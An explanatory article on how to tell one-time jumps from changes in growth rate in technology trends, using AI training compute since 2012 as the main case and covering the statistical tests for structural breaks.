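# Changes in the growth rate of technology trends compared with one-time jumps

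## What is the difference between a jump and a change in growth rate?

A technology trend is a record of one measure of performance or cost over time, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys or the price of sequencing a genome. Many of these measures change by a roughly constant percentage each year for long stretches, and forecasters rely on that regularity. Sometimes a trend jumps, moving to a higher level at once and then continuing at its old rate. Its growth rate can also change, which may not be striking at first but takes the trend further from its old path each year.

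Economists draw the same distinction for whole economies. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) treats the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in the level of a set of American economic series, and the slowdown after the 1973 oil price shock as a change in the growth rate of national output.

### Level, growth rate and the logarithmic scale

A hypothetical machine's speed starts at 1 in year 0 and doubles every year: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The level is the value at a given date, so the level in year 4 is 16. The growth rate is the proportional change in the level per year, here 100%. The doubling time is how long the level takes to double at its current growth rate, here one year.

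On an ordinary axis, these numbers make a curve that keeps getting steeper. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 16 to 32, and the numbers fall on a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Base-2 logarithms are easiest here because they give the slope in doublings per year. The logs of the six numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the slope is 1. Growth rates are also fairer to compare in doublings per year than in percentages. A quantity that quadruples every year grows by 300% a year, which sounds three times as fast as 100%, but it doubles twice a year instead of once.

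### One equation for both

A single equation covers jumps and rate changes:

log y = a + bt + d·[t ≥ T] + c·(t − T)·[t ≥ T]

Here y is the level and t is the time in years. T is the breakpoint, the date when the trend can change its level, its growth rate or both. The square bracket equals 0 before T and 1 from T onward. Before T, the equation reduces to a + bt, where a is the log of the starting level and b is the old growth rate. From T onward, d is the jump, which raises the whole line by a fixed amount. The term with c is the rate change, or bend. It is zero at T and grows every year after that, so it changes the line's slope without creating a gap. A positive c means an acceleration, and a negative c means a slowdown.

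The slope, or growth rate, is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. The slope ratio is the new slope divided by the old one, (b + c)/b. Both d and c can differ from zero in the same trend, and the table shows their effects separately and together. All three invented series double yearly until a breakpoint in year 5. The jump multiplies the level by four (d = 2), and the rate change takes growth from one doubling a year to two (c = 1).

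| Year | Old trend continued | Jump only | Rate change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 32 | 128 |
| 6 | 64 | 256 | 128 | 512 |
| 7 | 128 | 512 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| 9 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 131,072 |

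After a jump alone, the level is four times the old trend in both year 5 and year 10. After a rate change alone, the level matches the old trend in year 5, then is twice the old trend in year 6 and 32 times in year 10. Both series are at 512 in year 7, so someone who knew only the early years and that figure could not tell which change had happened.

Public health researchers often use this equation, usually with the outcome itself in place of its logarithm, to judge whether a new law or vaccine changed anything. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, fitted it to 190 published series. The equation is easy to get wrong. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, multiplied the slope coefficient by t instead of t − T,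 and they issued a corrigendum (2020) because the error could lead readers to misinterpret the estimates. For example, the series in the rate-change column above never jumps, and from year 5 it follows log y = 2t − 5. The uncorrected equation gives −5 for the coefficient meant to measure the jump, which would suggest that the level fell to one thirty-second of its value.

Two correct accounts of the same change in growth rate can give dates one period apart, because conventions for the break date differ. The manual page *Unit Root Tests with a Breakpoint*, for the statistics package EViews, defines the break date as the first date of the new regime and notes that much of the literature uses the last date of the old one.

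### Close up, a jump is a short burst of growth

The jump-only series rises from 16 in year 4 to 128 in year 5, which is three doublings in one year. The two extra doublings may have come on a single day, with a new machine, or the level may have doubled every four months. The annual figures would be the same in both cases.

Kaddoura (2026) proves a version of this for economic relationships that shift over time in *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models*. Kaddoura's model allows only bends, but it can reproduce a jump exactly if it may bend at two neighbouring dates. The relationship is then flat, steep for one period, and flat again. Without observations inside that period, the data can't distinguish a jump from a steep climb.

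A climb of this sort is a temporary burst, in which growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate at a higher level. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list it among their six patterns of change, as a temporary slope change that leads to a level change. Most technological jumps are probably bursts if one looks closely enough. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for sudden advances and ran into this problem with altitude records. An object passes through every height on its way up, so strictly speaking nobody has ever made a jump in altitude. AI Impacts could only ask what height an object had reached within some period, and for pellets shot into space in 1957 it chose one day of travel, somewhat arbitrarily by Grace's account.

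A long burst of faster growth can also look like a jump if the data points are far enough apart. Suppose that after year 10 the rate-change series returns to one doubling a year. It then stays permanently at 32 times the old trend. A chart with one point every twenty years would show a step up but not the five years of faster growth that produced it.

### What has to be settled before a case can be classified

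To classify a case as a jump or a rate change, one has to specify the measure, the time window, how long a new rate must hold, and the scale.

Whether a technology shows a jump can depend on what is measured. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. That was a large jump for short messages. But Grace calculates that ships were still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, so a chart of the time needed to send a long document would show no jump in 1858.

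Whether a trend looks like a jump or a change in growth rate can depend on the period charted, as the pyramids show. By Grace's figures, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century and five record-breaking pyramids the record stood at 146.5 metres. A chart that stops at Djoser ends with a jump, while one that runs for another century shows a new and much faster growth rate. Grace thinks the change in growth rate is the more basic description and Djoser was only the start of it. But nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years afterwards, so over the whole span the faster growth was a temporary burst.

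There is no natural minimum time that a new growth rate must last to count as a rate change rather than a burst, and the working rules are lenient. Turner and colleagues drew on studies with at least three observations on each side of the interruption. AI Impacts started a new trend at the third point of a faster run. Three points are enough to estimate a slope but not much more, and statistical tests are needed to tell whether the slope stands out from noise. A sensible claim of a rate change therefore includes its duration, as in "twice the old rate for at least five years", and leaves open that the rate may fall back afterwards.

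Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to choose the expected pattern before they look at the outcome, because a pattern chosen to fit the data often reflects random fluctuations. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow for technology trends, because people usually ask the question after seeing the chart.

### Scale, and curves with no breakpoint

The old trend in the table gains 1 unit in its first year and 512 in its tenth. On a linear axis it seems to lie flat for years and then take off, although the growth rate never changes. The position of the apparent elbow depends on where the chart ends, and redrawing the chart to end in year 5 moves the elbow several years earlier. Because steady exponential growth looks like acceleration on a linear axis, a claim that a technology has sped up needs a logarithmic axis, or at least a statement that the claim is about absolute amounts.

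Some trends curve upward throughout, even on a logarithmic axis, because their growth rate rises continuously and there is no single date on which it changed. For example, a quantity's first doubling might take four years, the next two years, the next one year, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it approaches infinity at a finite date, which is year 8 in this example.

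Whether something counts as a jump can depend on whether the earlier trend is treated as an exponential or a hyperbola. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, as a stand-in for ships in general, and found it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warship sizes had been growing more like a hyperbola, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Grace had also counted eight or eleven jumps in the warship trends themselves, depending on the measure, but there were none relative to the hyperbola.

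The equation with a breakpoint can also be fitted to a smooth curve. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, shows that if warming speeds up continuously, a test for a break will, given enough data, detect and date one even though nothing in particular happened on that date. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019), which uses the bend-only form of the equation, notes that straight segments are most likely an approximation to reality. It seems right to treat breakpoints in technology trends the same way. A fitted breakpoint conveniently summarizes when growth was slower and when it was faster, but showing that it marks an event requires other evidence, such as a known invention or a surge of investment.

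### Measuring a jump in years

A fourfold jump is large for a technology that doubles every fifty years and small for one that doubles every six months. AI Impacts therefore measures a jump in years of progress at the old rate, minus the time that actually passed. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example with linear growth. A measure that has been gaining 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later it reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a technology that stands still for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once counts as having made no jump.

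For exponential growth, one counts doublings instead of units. The size of the jump in the equation is d/b, which for the jump-only series is 2/1, or two years.

Nuclear weapons were clearly a jump in explosive power, but the size of that jump in years of progress depends largely on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. Grace puts conventional explosives at between about 0.5 and 2 times the effectiveness of TNT over roughly a thousand years of development, and early nuclear weapons at about 4,500 times. If the earlier trend was exponential, effectiveness doubled twice in a thousand years, and nuclear weapons represented some 5,600 years of progress at that rate. If it was linear, they represented three million years.

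AI Impacts' method can misclassify a change in growth rate as a jump. AI Impacts compares each new data point with the old trend and accepts a faster pace only after two surprises in a row. Suppose a technology's growth rate doubles without any jump, and the historical record has one point every twenty years. The first point after the change would show forty years of progress at the old rate, which is twenty years ahead of the trend and well over AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. With yearly data, the same change would appear as a series of one-year surprises, each too small to count.

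### Why the question came up in the debate over AI takeoff

AI Impacts was collecting these cases because they might help explain AI takeoff, in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last, from minutes or days (fast) to decades or centuries (slow). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

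However, growth can be very fast and still be continuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is perfectly continuous but very steep. The LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses "discontinuous" only for a step in AI's capability or in its growth rate, not for very fast growth along one accelerating curve. The essay finds two breaks in Bostrom's scenario, one when AI matches humans at all cognitive tasks and another when AI does most of the work of improving itself. Both are breaks in the growth rate, and capability need not jump at either. Christiano expects no break even in the growth rate, only a continuation of the hyperbolic growth that the world economy has followed so far.

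So much of the disagreement is about whether the growth rate will change abruptly or smoothly, while the historical catalogue that people consult for precedents records jumps in level. Grace noticed that sharp changes in the growth rate often accompanied these jumps, and listed as an open question whether a discontinuity in the rate differs from one in the level when thinking about AI.

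## What happened to AI training compute around 2012?

AI training compute is a well-documented example of a change in growth rate. Until about 2010, the compute used to train a notable machine learning system doubled roughly every 20 months. Since then, it has doubled about every six months. People usually date the change to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images, won the ImageNet competition and drew wide attention to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Training compute may also have jumped in late 2015, when a few companies began to train far larger systems than everyone else.

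### How researchers estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers often leave the total out of their papers, so others have to estimate it from the system's design or the hardware used to train it.

Both methods work for AlexNet. The network needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, and each step is two operations. Training on an image takes about three times as much work as processing it, because the computer also has to run backwards through the network to adjust the network. Training went through a set of 1.2 million images 90 times. Multiplying these numbers gives just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

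An estimate based on the hardware gives nearly the same total. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Each could in theory perform 1.58 trillion operations a second. If they averaged a third of that, training used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Both calculations come from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that later work cites as *AI and Compute* (2018). The two calculations agree more closely than usual. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, and only within a factor of ten for older ones, whose papers often omit details of the computer. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps the largest public database of such estimates, labels its figures as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Errors of this size have little effect on the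 slope of a trend that covers nearly twenty orders of magnitude, but they have more effect on the estimated date of a bend or size of a jump.

### The doubling times before and after

Amodei and Hernandez looked at 15 systems from 2012 to 2018 and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth each year. In 2019 OpenAI added ten older results going back to 1959, in which compute doubled about every two years. That is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The booms and busts in AI funding were barely visible in the older data.

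Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected far more data, covering 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They counted only the compute used in each system's final training run, left out a few systems with unusually low compute, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute for the rest.

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time in months | 95% interval |
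|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | All | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2–31.3 |
| 1952–2011 | All | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6–25.0 |
| 2010–2022 | All | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 |
| 2012–2022 | All | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 |
| 2016–2022 | Regular | 60 | 5.9 | 4.4–7.9 |
| 2016–2022 | Very large | 19 | 10.7 | 7.9–25.6 |

The growth rate rose nearly fourfold around 2010, and the intervals for the rates before and after are far apart. The new rate is much slower than OpenAI's estimate, mostly because the two cover different periods. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to September 2012 through December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. Growth was unusually fast over those five years and slowed afterward.

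Suppose training compute starts at AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in September 2012. At the old doubling time of 19.6 months, it doubles 6.1 times in ten years, growing 70-fold to 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the new doubling time of 5.7 months, it doubles 21 times, growing about 2.2 million-fold to 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The old trend would not have reached that level until about 2047. Even if compute had jumped a hundredfold in 2012 and then grown at the old rate, it would have been about 300 times lower in 2022 than under the new trend.

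The largest system that Epoch AI lists for 2022 used 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within a factor of three of the projection based on a 5.7-month doubling time. A doubling time of 3.4 months would have led to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 7,000 times what that system used. But ten-year projections are very sensitive to the doubling time. Across the table's interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months, they vary by a factor of roughly 100.

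### Was there a jump in 2015 as well?

The last two rows of the table divide recent systems into two groups. Sevilla and colleagues noticed that from late 2015 some systems used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Compute for the other systems kept doubling about every six months. The split probably arose because large companies became willing to spend more on training than earlier budgets would have suggested. Rough estimates put the cost of training at $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, and $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3.

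On this reading, the growth rate rose around 2010 with little or no shift in level, and training compute for the largest systems jumped about five years later. A 10- to 100-fold jump is 3.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would have taken 1.6 to 3.2 years on the post-2010 trend and 6 to 12 years on the slower trend of the previous half-century. The jump would therefore fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on the newer trend but might have met it on the older one.

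The 2015 jump is also odd because most of the field did not take part, so it appears as a step in a chart of record-holding systems but not in a chart of typical ones. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the very large systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They say they are not confident in the distinction, and describe an alternative with only one group, whose doubling time lengthened from four months to five after 2017. They prefer two groups because the change in funding was so large and because a single fast trend failed to predict what came after 2017.

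Epoch AI tested the question more formally with data up to May 2024. For systems that ranked among the ten largest at their release, it compared a straight line on a logarithmic scale with fits that allowed a bend, or a bend and a break in level. Both alternatives fit clearly better than the straight line, with a breakpoint in 2018 and slower growth afterwards. The best fit includes a break in level only if the data include two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

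Those two systems are now even less reliable evidence. OpenAI's analysis reported a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, roughly 200 times less. The lower figure may leave out the games that the system played against itself to generate training data, which took most of its compute. If we use only AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the lower figure lengthens the doubling time from 3.3 months to 5.8, almost exactly the long-run rate.

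The same list weakens the evidence for the first step of the jump. It gives 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the original AlphaGo of October 2015 and 3.0 × 10²⁰ for a little-known language model from December 2014. If those figures are right, AlphaGo barely beat the existing record. The rate change is well supported, but the jump could easily result from a few uncertain estimates.

### The date, and the choice of systems

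Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as the start of the fast era, although AlexNet makes 2012 an obvious choice. They prefer the earlier date because much of what made AlexNet notable already existed before 2012. Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006. By 2010 some networks had nine hidden layers, one more than AlexNet by the same count. Leading groups in speech recognition turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

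The compute data can't settle whether the growth rate changed in 2010 or 2012. Moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 transfers only seven systems from one era to the other and changes the later doubling time by a tenth of a month. Epoch AI's current list has only ten systems for 2010 and 2011, and the largest used about 150 times as much compute as the smallest. Two years of growth at the new rate amounts to a factor of about 18, which is small enough for this scatter to hide. There is also no clear gap between the trend lines to mark the date. The older line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the newer one begins at about 10¹⁵, a fivefold difference that is within the error OpenAI allowed for a single system of that age.

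The older trend rests on only 19 systems over 58 years, about one every three years. A gradual acceleration could look like a sudden change in the growth rate in data this sparse. Epoch AI raises the possibility that growth has sped up smoothly over the whole period, although it found no robust sign of this in the data after 2010.

The measured growth rate also depends on which systems are included. Amodei and Hernandez selected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. Sevilla and colleagues looked for systems with more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a significant advance in performance or notable use, but relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onward. Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, more than 5,000 citations is enough for a system to count as notable, and so is a high training cost. Compute therefore now affects which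 systems enter the dataset, which could make recent growth look faster than it was, because an expensive new system can be included before it has gathered citations.

Epoch AI's estimates of growth in training compute vary with the systems included. From 2010 to May 2024, compute grew 4.1-fold a year for all notable systems and 5.3-fold a year for those in the top ten at release. Epoch's older definition of a large system gives 3.7-fold growth a year. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, but they started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. These rates correspond to doubling times of 3.7 to 6.4 months, a range wide enough to matter for forecasts, but all far shorter than the 20 months of the earlier era.

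### Where the extra growth came from

Training compute is the product of each chip's speed, the number of chips and the time they run, adjusted for how fully developers use them. Epoch AI estimated how fast each part has grown among the largest systems since 2018. Measuring growth in doublings per year is convenient because the rates for the parts can be added together.

| Part | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
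|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 0.50 |
| More chips | 1.69× | 0.76 |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 0.61 |

The total is 1.9 doublings a year, slightly below the 2.1 that Epoch gets from training compute directly, because some systems lack data on some of the parts. Better use of the chips adds perhaps 10% a year, but only 22 systems have figures for it.

Before 2010, training compute grew by about 0.6 doublings a year. Faster chips alone now contribute 0.5. So hardware seems to have kept improving at about its old pace, and the acceleration came from developers using more chips for longer. The comparison is rough because the recent chip data begin years after the acceleration, but OpenAI's description of the early period is similar. Most of the results it studied from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. The number of chips rose about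 tenfold, and the speed of each rose about fivefold.

Each research group could switch from ordinary processors to GPUs only once. The switch increased the compute a group could afford, and later growth depended on how fast GPUs improved and how many the group bought. The gain was probably larger than the chips' rated speeds suggest. OpenAI assumes that training uses 33% of a GPU's theoretical speed but only 17% of an ordinary processor's. Because groups switched in different years, their one-time gains would have been spread over a period of faster growth for the field.

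Software for training on many chips also improved in steps. It was uncommon before 2014, and even after that, adding more chips to a training run brought diminishing returns. Around 2016, new methods greatly increased the number of chips developers could use effectively, at least for some applications. Each step was a one-time improvement, but together they let developers keep adding chips year after year.

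Epoch AI suggests that experiments before 2018 were small relative to the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that larger networks worked better. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, training runs needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. Epoch is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the slowdown among the largest systems. If it is right, the growth of the mid-2010s was partly a temporary burst on top of a lasting change in the growth rate.

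Higher spending pays for the extra chips and longer runs, so it isn't a fourth part to add to the table. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and compute 5-fold. Compute per dollar is therefore growing about 1.4-fold a year, which is roughly what one would expect from improvements in chip performance per dollar.

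Spending on training kept growing instead of jumping once to a new level, so it could sustain a new growth rate in compute. Training runs will probably stop getting longer before spending stops growing. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and it expects the largest language models to reach that limit around 2027. If the speed and number of chips kept growing as they have since 2018, compute growth would fall from about 4.2-fold a year to 2.7-fold once runs stopped getting longer. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

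### Has the new rate held?

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives fivefold growth, and adds that if the trend continued, the most compute-intensive systems could use about 3,000 times as much training compute by 2030 as today's. For all notable systems since 2010, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.7-fold a year, based on 428 observations. This means compute doubled every 5.4 months, close to the 5.6 months in the 2022 analysis, which used less than a quarter as many systems.

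Projecting from one large system to later ones is a more direct check on the growth rate. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in May 2020. Epoch AI calculated that growth of four- to fivefold a year would lead to between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. It estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The projection also holds for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute doubled every 5.8 months on average, or grew about 4.2-fold a year.

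The faster rate has lasted for about fifteen years, although training compute for the very largest systems grew even faster before 2018. There is less evidence for the most recent part of that period. To stay on a fivefold-a-year path from Grok 4, someone would have had to train a system with nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. The individual estimates in Epoch AI's list of notable systems end in September 2025, so they do not show whether anyone did.

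## How can a rate change be told from a jump or from noise?

The growth rate of training compute rose nearly fourfold around 2010, and a change that large is visible on any logarithmic chart. Smaller changes are harder to see because technology data are noisy. A shortage, a recession or a new factory can push a cost far from its trend without changing the trend. Economists have several tests for whether a trend has changed, and all of them require data from after the change. How much data they require depends on the size of the change, the amount of noise and whether a bad year has a lasting effect on the level.

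### A break at a known date

The Chow test is for a break whose date the analyst knows in advance, such as the year a law took effect. The analyst fits the trend twice, once without the term in question and once with it, and compares the errors. An extra term nearly always brings the line closer to the data, because a more flexible line can follow some of the noise. The test shows whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

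F = [(S₀ − S₁) / k] ÷ [S₁ / (n − p)]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors without the extra terms, and S₁ is the sum with them. There are k extra terms and n data points, and the larger equation has p parameters.

Suppose an analyst has 24 years of data and wants to know whether the growth rate changed in year 12. The smaller equation allows a jump in that year but no bend, and its squared errors add up to 1.1. Adding the bend reduces the total to 0.8. The larger equation has four parameters (a, b, c and d), which leaves 24 − 4 = 20 degrees of freedom, so F is 0.3 divided by 0.8/20, or 7.5. If the growth rate had never changed and the errors were independent, F would exceed 4.35 only 5% of the time. The analyst would therefore conclude that the growth rate had changed.

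An F-test can identify a rate change only if the equations with and without the rate change both include the jump. If the analyst added the jump and the rate change together, a high F would show only that the level, the growth rate, or both had changed. Perron therefore used three versions of the broken trend, which allowed a change in the level, in the growth rate, or in both.

Perron also took the dates 1929 and 1973 as given. Zivot and Andrews objected, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, that economists single out those two years because they know what output did afterwards, so the dates are not independent of the data.

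### A break at an unknown date

With most technology trends, someone notices a break on a chart and looks for an explanation later. The Quandt–Andrews test suits these cases because it doesn't require a break date chosen in advance. The analyst runs the Chow test at every candidate date and keeps the largest F-statistic. The search usually leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, because a line fitted to only a few points can have almost any slope.

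The largest of many F values tends to be higher than the F value at a date fixed beforehand, so the test needs a stricter threshold. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives a 1% threshold of 12.16 when one parameter may change. The 1% threshold for a known date and a large sample would be 6.63. The 5% threshold for an unknown date is about 8.7, so the F of 7.5 in the example would not be enough if the analyst had picked year 12 by looking at the chart. An analyst who picked the date with the highest F and then used the 1% threshold for a known date would find a break in more than 10% of series that had none.

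Even the stricter thresholds are too lenient for short series. Hansen tested a seven-parameter forecasting equation for American GDP for a break, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The test statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72. But when Hansen simulated the data many times without a break, 10.6% of the simulations gave a statistic at least that large. The GDP series had about 200 observations, and many technology series have 20 or fewer. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the usual thresholds also perform poorly if the explanatory variables are very persistent or the amount of noise varies. They too recommend using simulations to set the threshold.

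The published thresholds also assume that the explanatory variables have no trend, which is not true of calendar time. One solution is to test yearly growth rates instead of levels. A rate change then appears as a lasting shift in average growth, and a jump appears as a single year of unusual growth.

The best estimate of the break date is the date that gives the smallest squared errors. If the errors rise steeply on either side of that date, the estimate is precise. In Hansen's GDP example, they hardly rose. The best date was the end of 1980, and one standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another method, which its inventors recommend for small and moderate breaks, gave an interval that ran from 1981 to the end of the data in 2011 and so excluded the best estimate.

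### Several breaks

A temporary burst has two breaks, one at each end. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) developed the theory for estimating several breaks and testing how many there are. Fitting every combination of break dates and keeping the best takes on the order of n² fits for two breaks and n³ for three, where n is the number of data points, so it soon becomes impractical. Bai and Perron found a method that needs only about n² steps for any number of breaks. Their *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (2003) also covers confidence intervals for the dates.

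The other approach is to find one break, split the data there, and repeat the test on each part until no part shows another break. This works because, in a long enough series, the best-fitting single break will fall on one of the true dates even if there are two. It works less well for short bursts, because a five-year burst in annual data provides only about five points for estimating the faster growth rate.

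Analysts can also fit several segmented lines and compare them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score with a penalty for every parameter:

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + p·ln(n)

Here S is the sum of squared errors, and the preferred fit has the lowest score. With 20 data points, each parameter adds ln 20, or about 3, to the score. A bend at an unknown date adds two parameters, its size and its date, so it has to reduce S by at least 26% to score lower than a straight line. A bend with a jump adds three parameters and has to reduce S by 36%. With 100 data points, a 9% reduction is enough for the bend alone.

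The BIC makes it easy to compare a straight line, a jump, a bend and a combination of the last two. But it picks the best candidate even if all of them are poor, and it doesn't give the probability of a false alarm. In this form, it also assumes that the errors are independent from year to year, which is probably wrong for technology costs.

### Do errors fade or accumulate?

Suppose a factory fire raises the price of memory chips by 20% above its trend. Perhaps the price returns to the old line once the factory reopens. Or perhaps it resumes its usual rate of decline from the higher level and never makes up the difference. These possibilities correspond to two models of noise:

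Independent scatter: log yₜ = a + bt + eₜ

Accumulating shocks: log yₜ = log yₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ

The second model is called a random walk with drift. Each shock e shifts the level permanently, so every year has a small jump, and a noticeable jump is an unusually large shock. After n years, the accumulated shocks are typically √n times as large as a single year's shock. The series can therefore move away from its old trend line for years and look as if its growth rate has changed, even though b has not.

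It is easy to mistake independent scatter around a trend for accumulating shocks, and vice versa. Perron showed that if a series scatters around a broken trend, the standard tests cannot rule out accumulating shocks, no matter how long the series is. After allowing for breaks at the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock, Perron rejected accumulating shocks for most of the American series. On that reading, only those two events had lasting effects. Conversely, assuming independent scatter when shocks accumulate leads to false bends. Finding the breaks and identifying the type of noise therefore depend on each other.

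For technologies, the best evidence on this comes from forecasting. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals, milk and beer. They kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. For each one, they made forecasts from various points in the past by averaging the previous five yearly changes and projecting that average up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs or prices.

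The forecast errors grew with time much as a random walk would predict. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from the error in the estimated growth rate, which matters more in longer forecasts. On average, the random walk model also forecast better than a trend line with independent scatter, especially over short periods.

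The squared errors were about twice as large as a simple random walk would produce. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's growth. Estimates from the individual series were lower, at about 25%, but most of these series are too short for a reliable estimate.

Farmer and Lafond's main result is that one simple model describes the forecast errors for very different technologies, as long as each has its own growth rate and amount of noise. For solar modules, the model gave a roughly 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. They saw clear trend breaks in their data, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts also improved with longer histories, up to the 16 years they tested in detail, as one would expect if growth rates were stable. This is some evidence against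 frequent large rate changes, but weaker evidence against small ones, since noise could easily hide them.

### How many years does it take to detect a rate change?

Suppose a technology's growth rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 a year in natural logarithms, which shortens its doubling time from about seven years to three and a half. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 a year, so a typical year's growth differs from the average by about 20 percentage points. Assume for now that the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change exactly. How long will it take for the change of 0.1 to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance?

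If shocks accumulate, the best estimate of the new growth rate is the average of the yearly changes since the break. After n years, its standard error is 0.2/√n. The change reaches two standard errors when 0.1 ≥ 2 × 0.2/√n, which means

n ≥ 4 × (0.2/0.1)² = 16 years.

By then, the technology would be about five times as far along as on the old trend (e^1.6 ≈ 5).

If the scatter is independent from year to year, detecting a rate change takes about six years. The standard error of a slope through n yearly points is 0.2 × √(12/(n(n² − 1))), which falls to 0.048 with six points. The wait is much shorter than when errors accumulate, because the gap between the old and new trends keeps growing while the errors don't build up. The six-year figure allows for a possible jump in level as well. If the analyst could rule out a jump, four years would be enough.

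Sixteen years is still optimistic. The estimated change is as likely to fall below its true value as above it, so after 16 years there is only a 50% chance that it will pass the threshold. An 80% chance requires about 32 years. If shocks carry over into the following year, as Farmer and Lafond think, even a 50% chance requires roughly 23 years with a carryover of 25%, or 30 years with a carryover of 63%.

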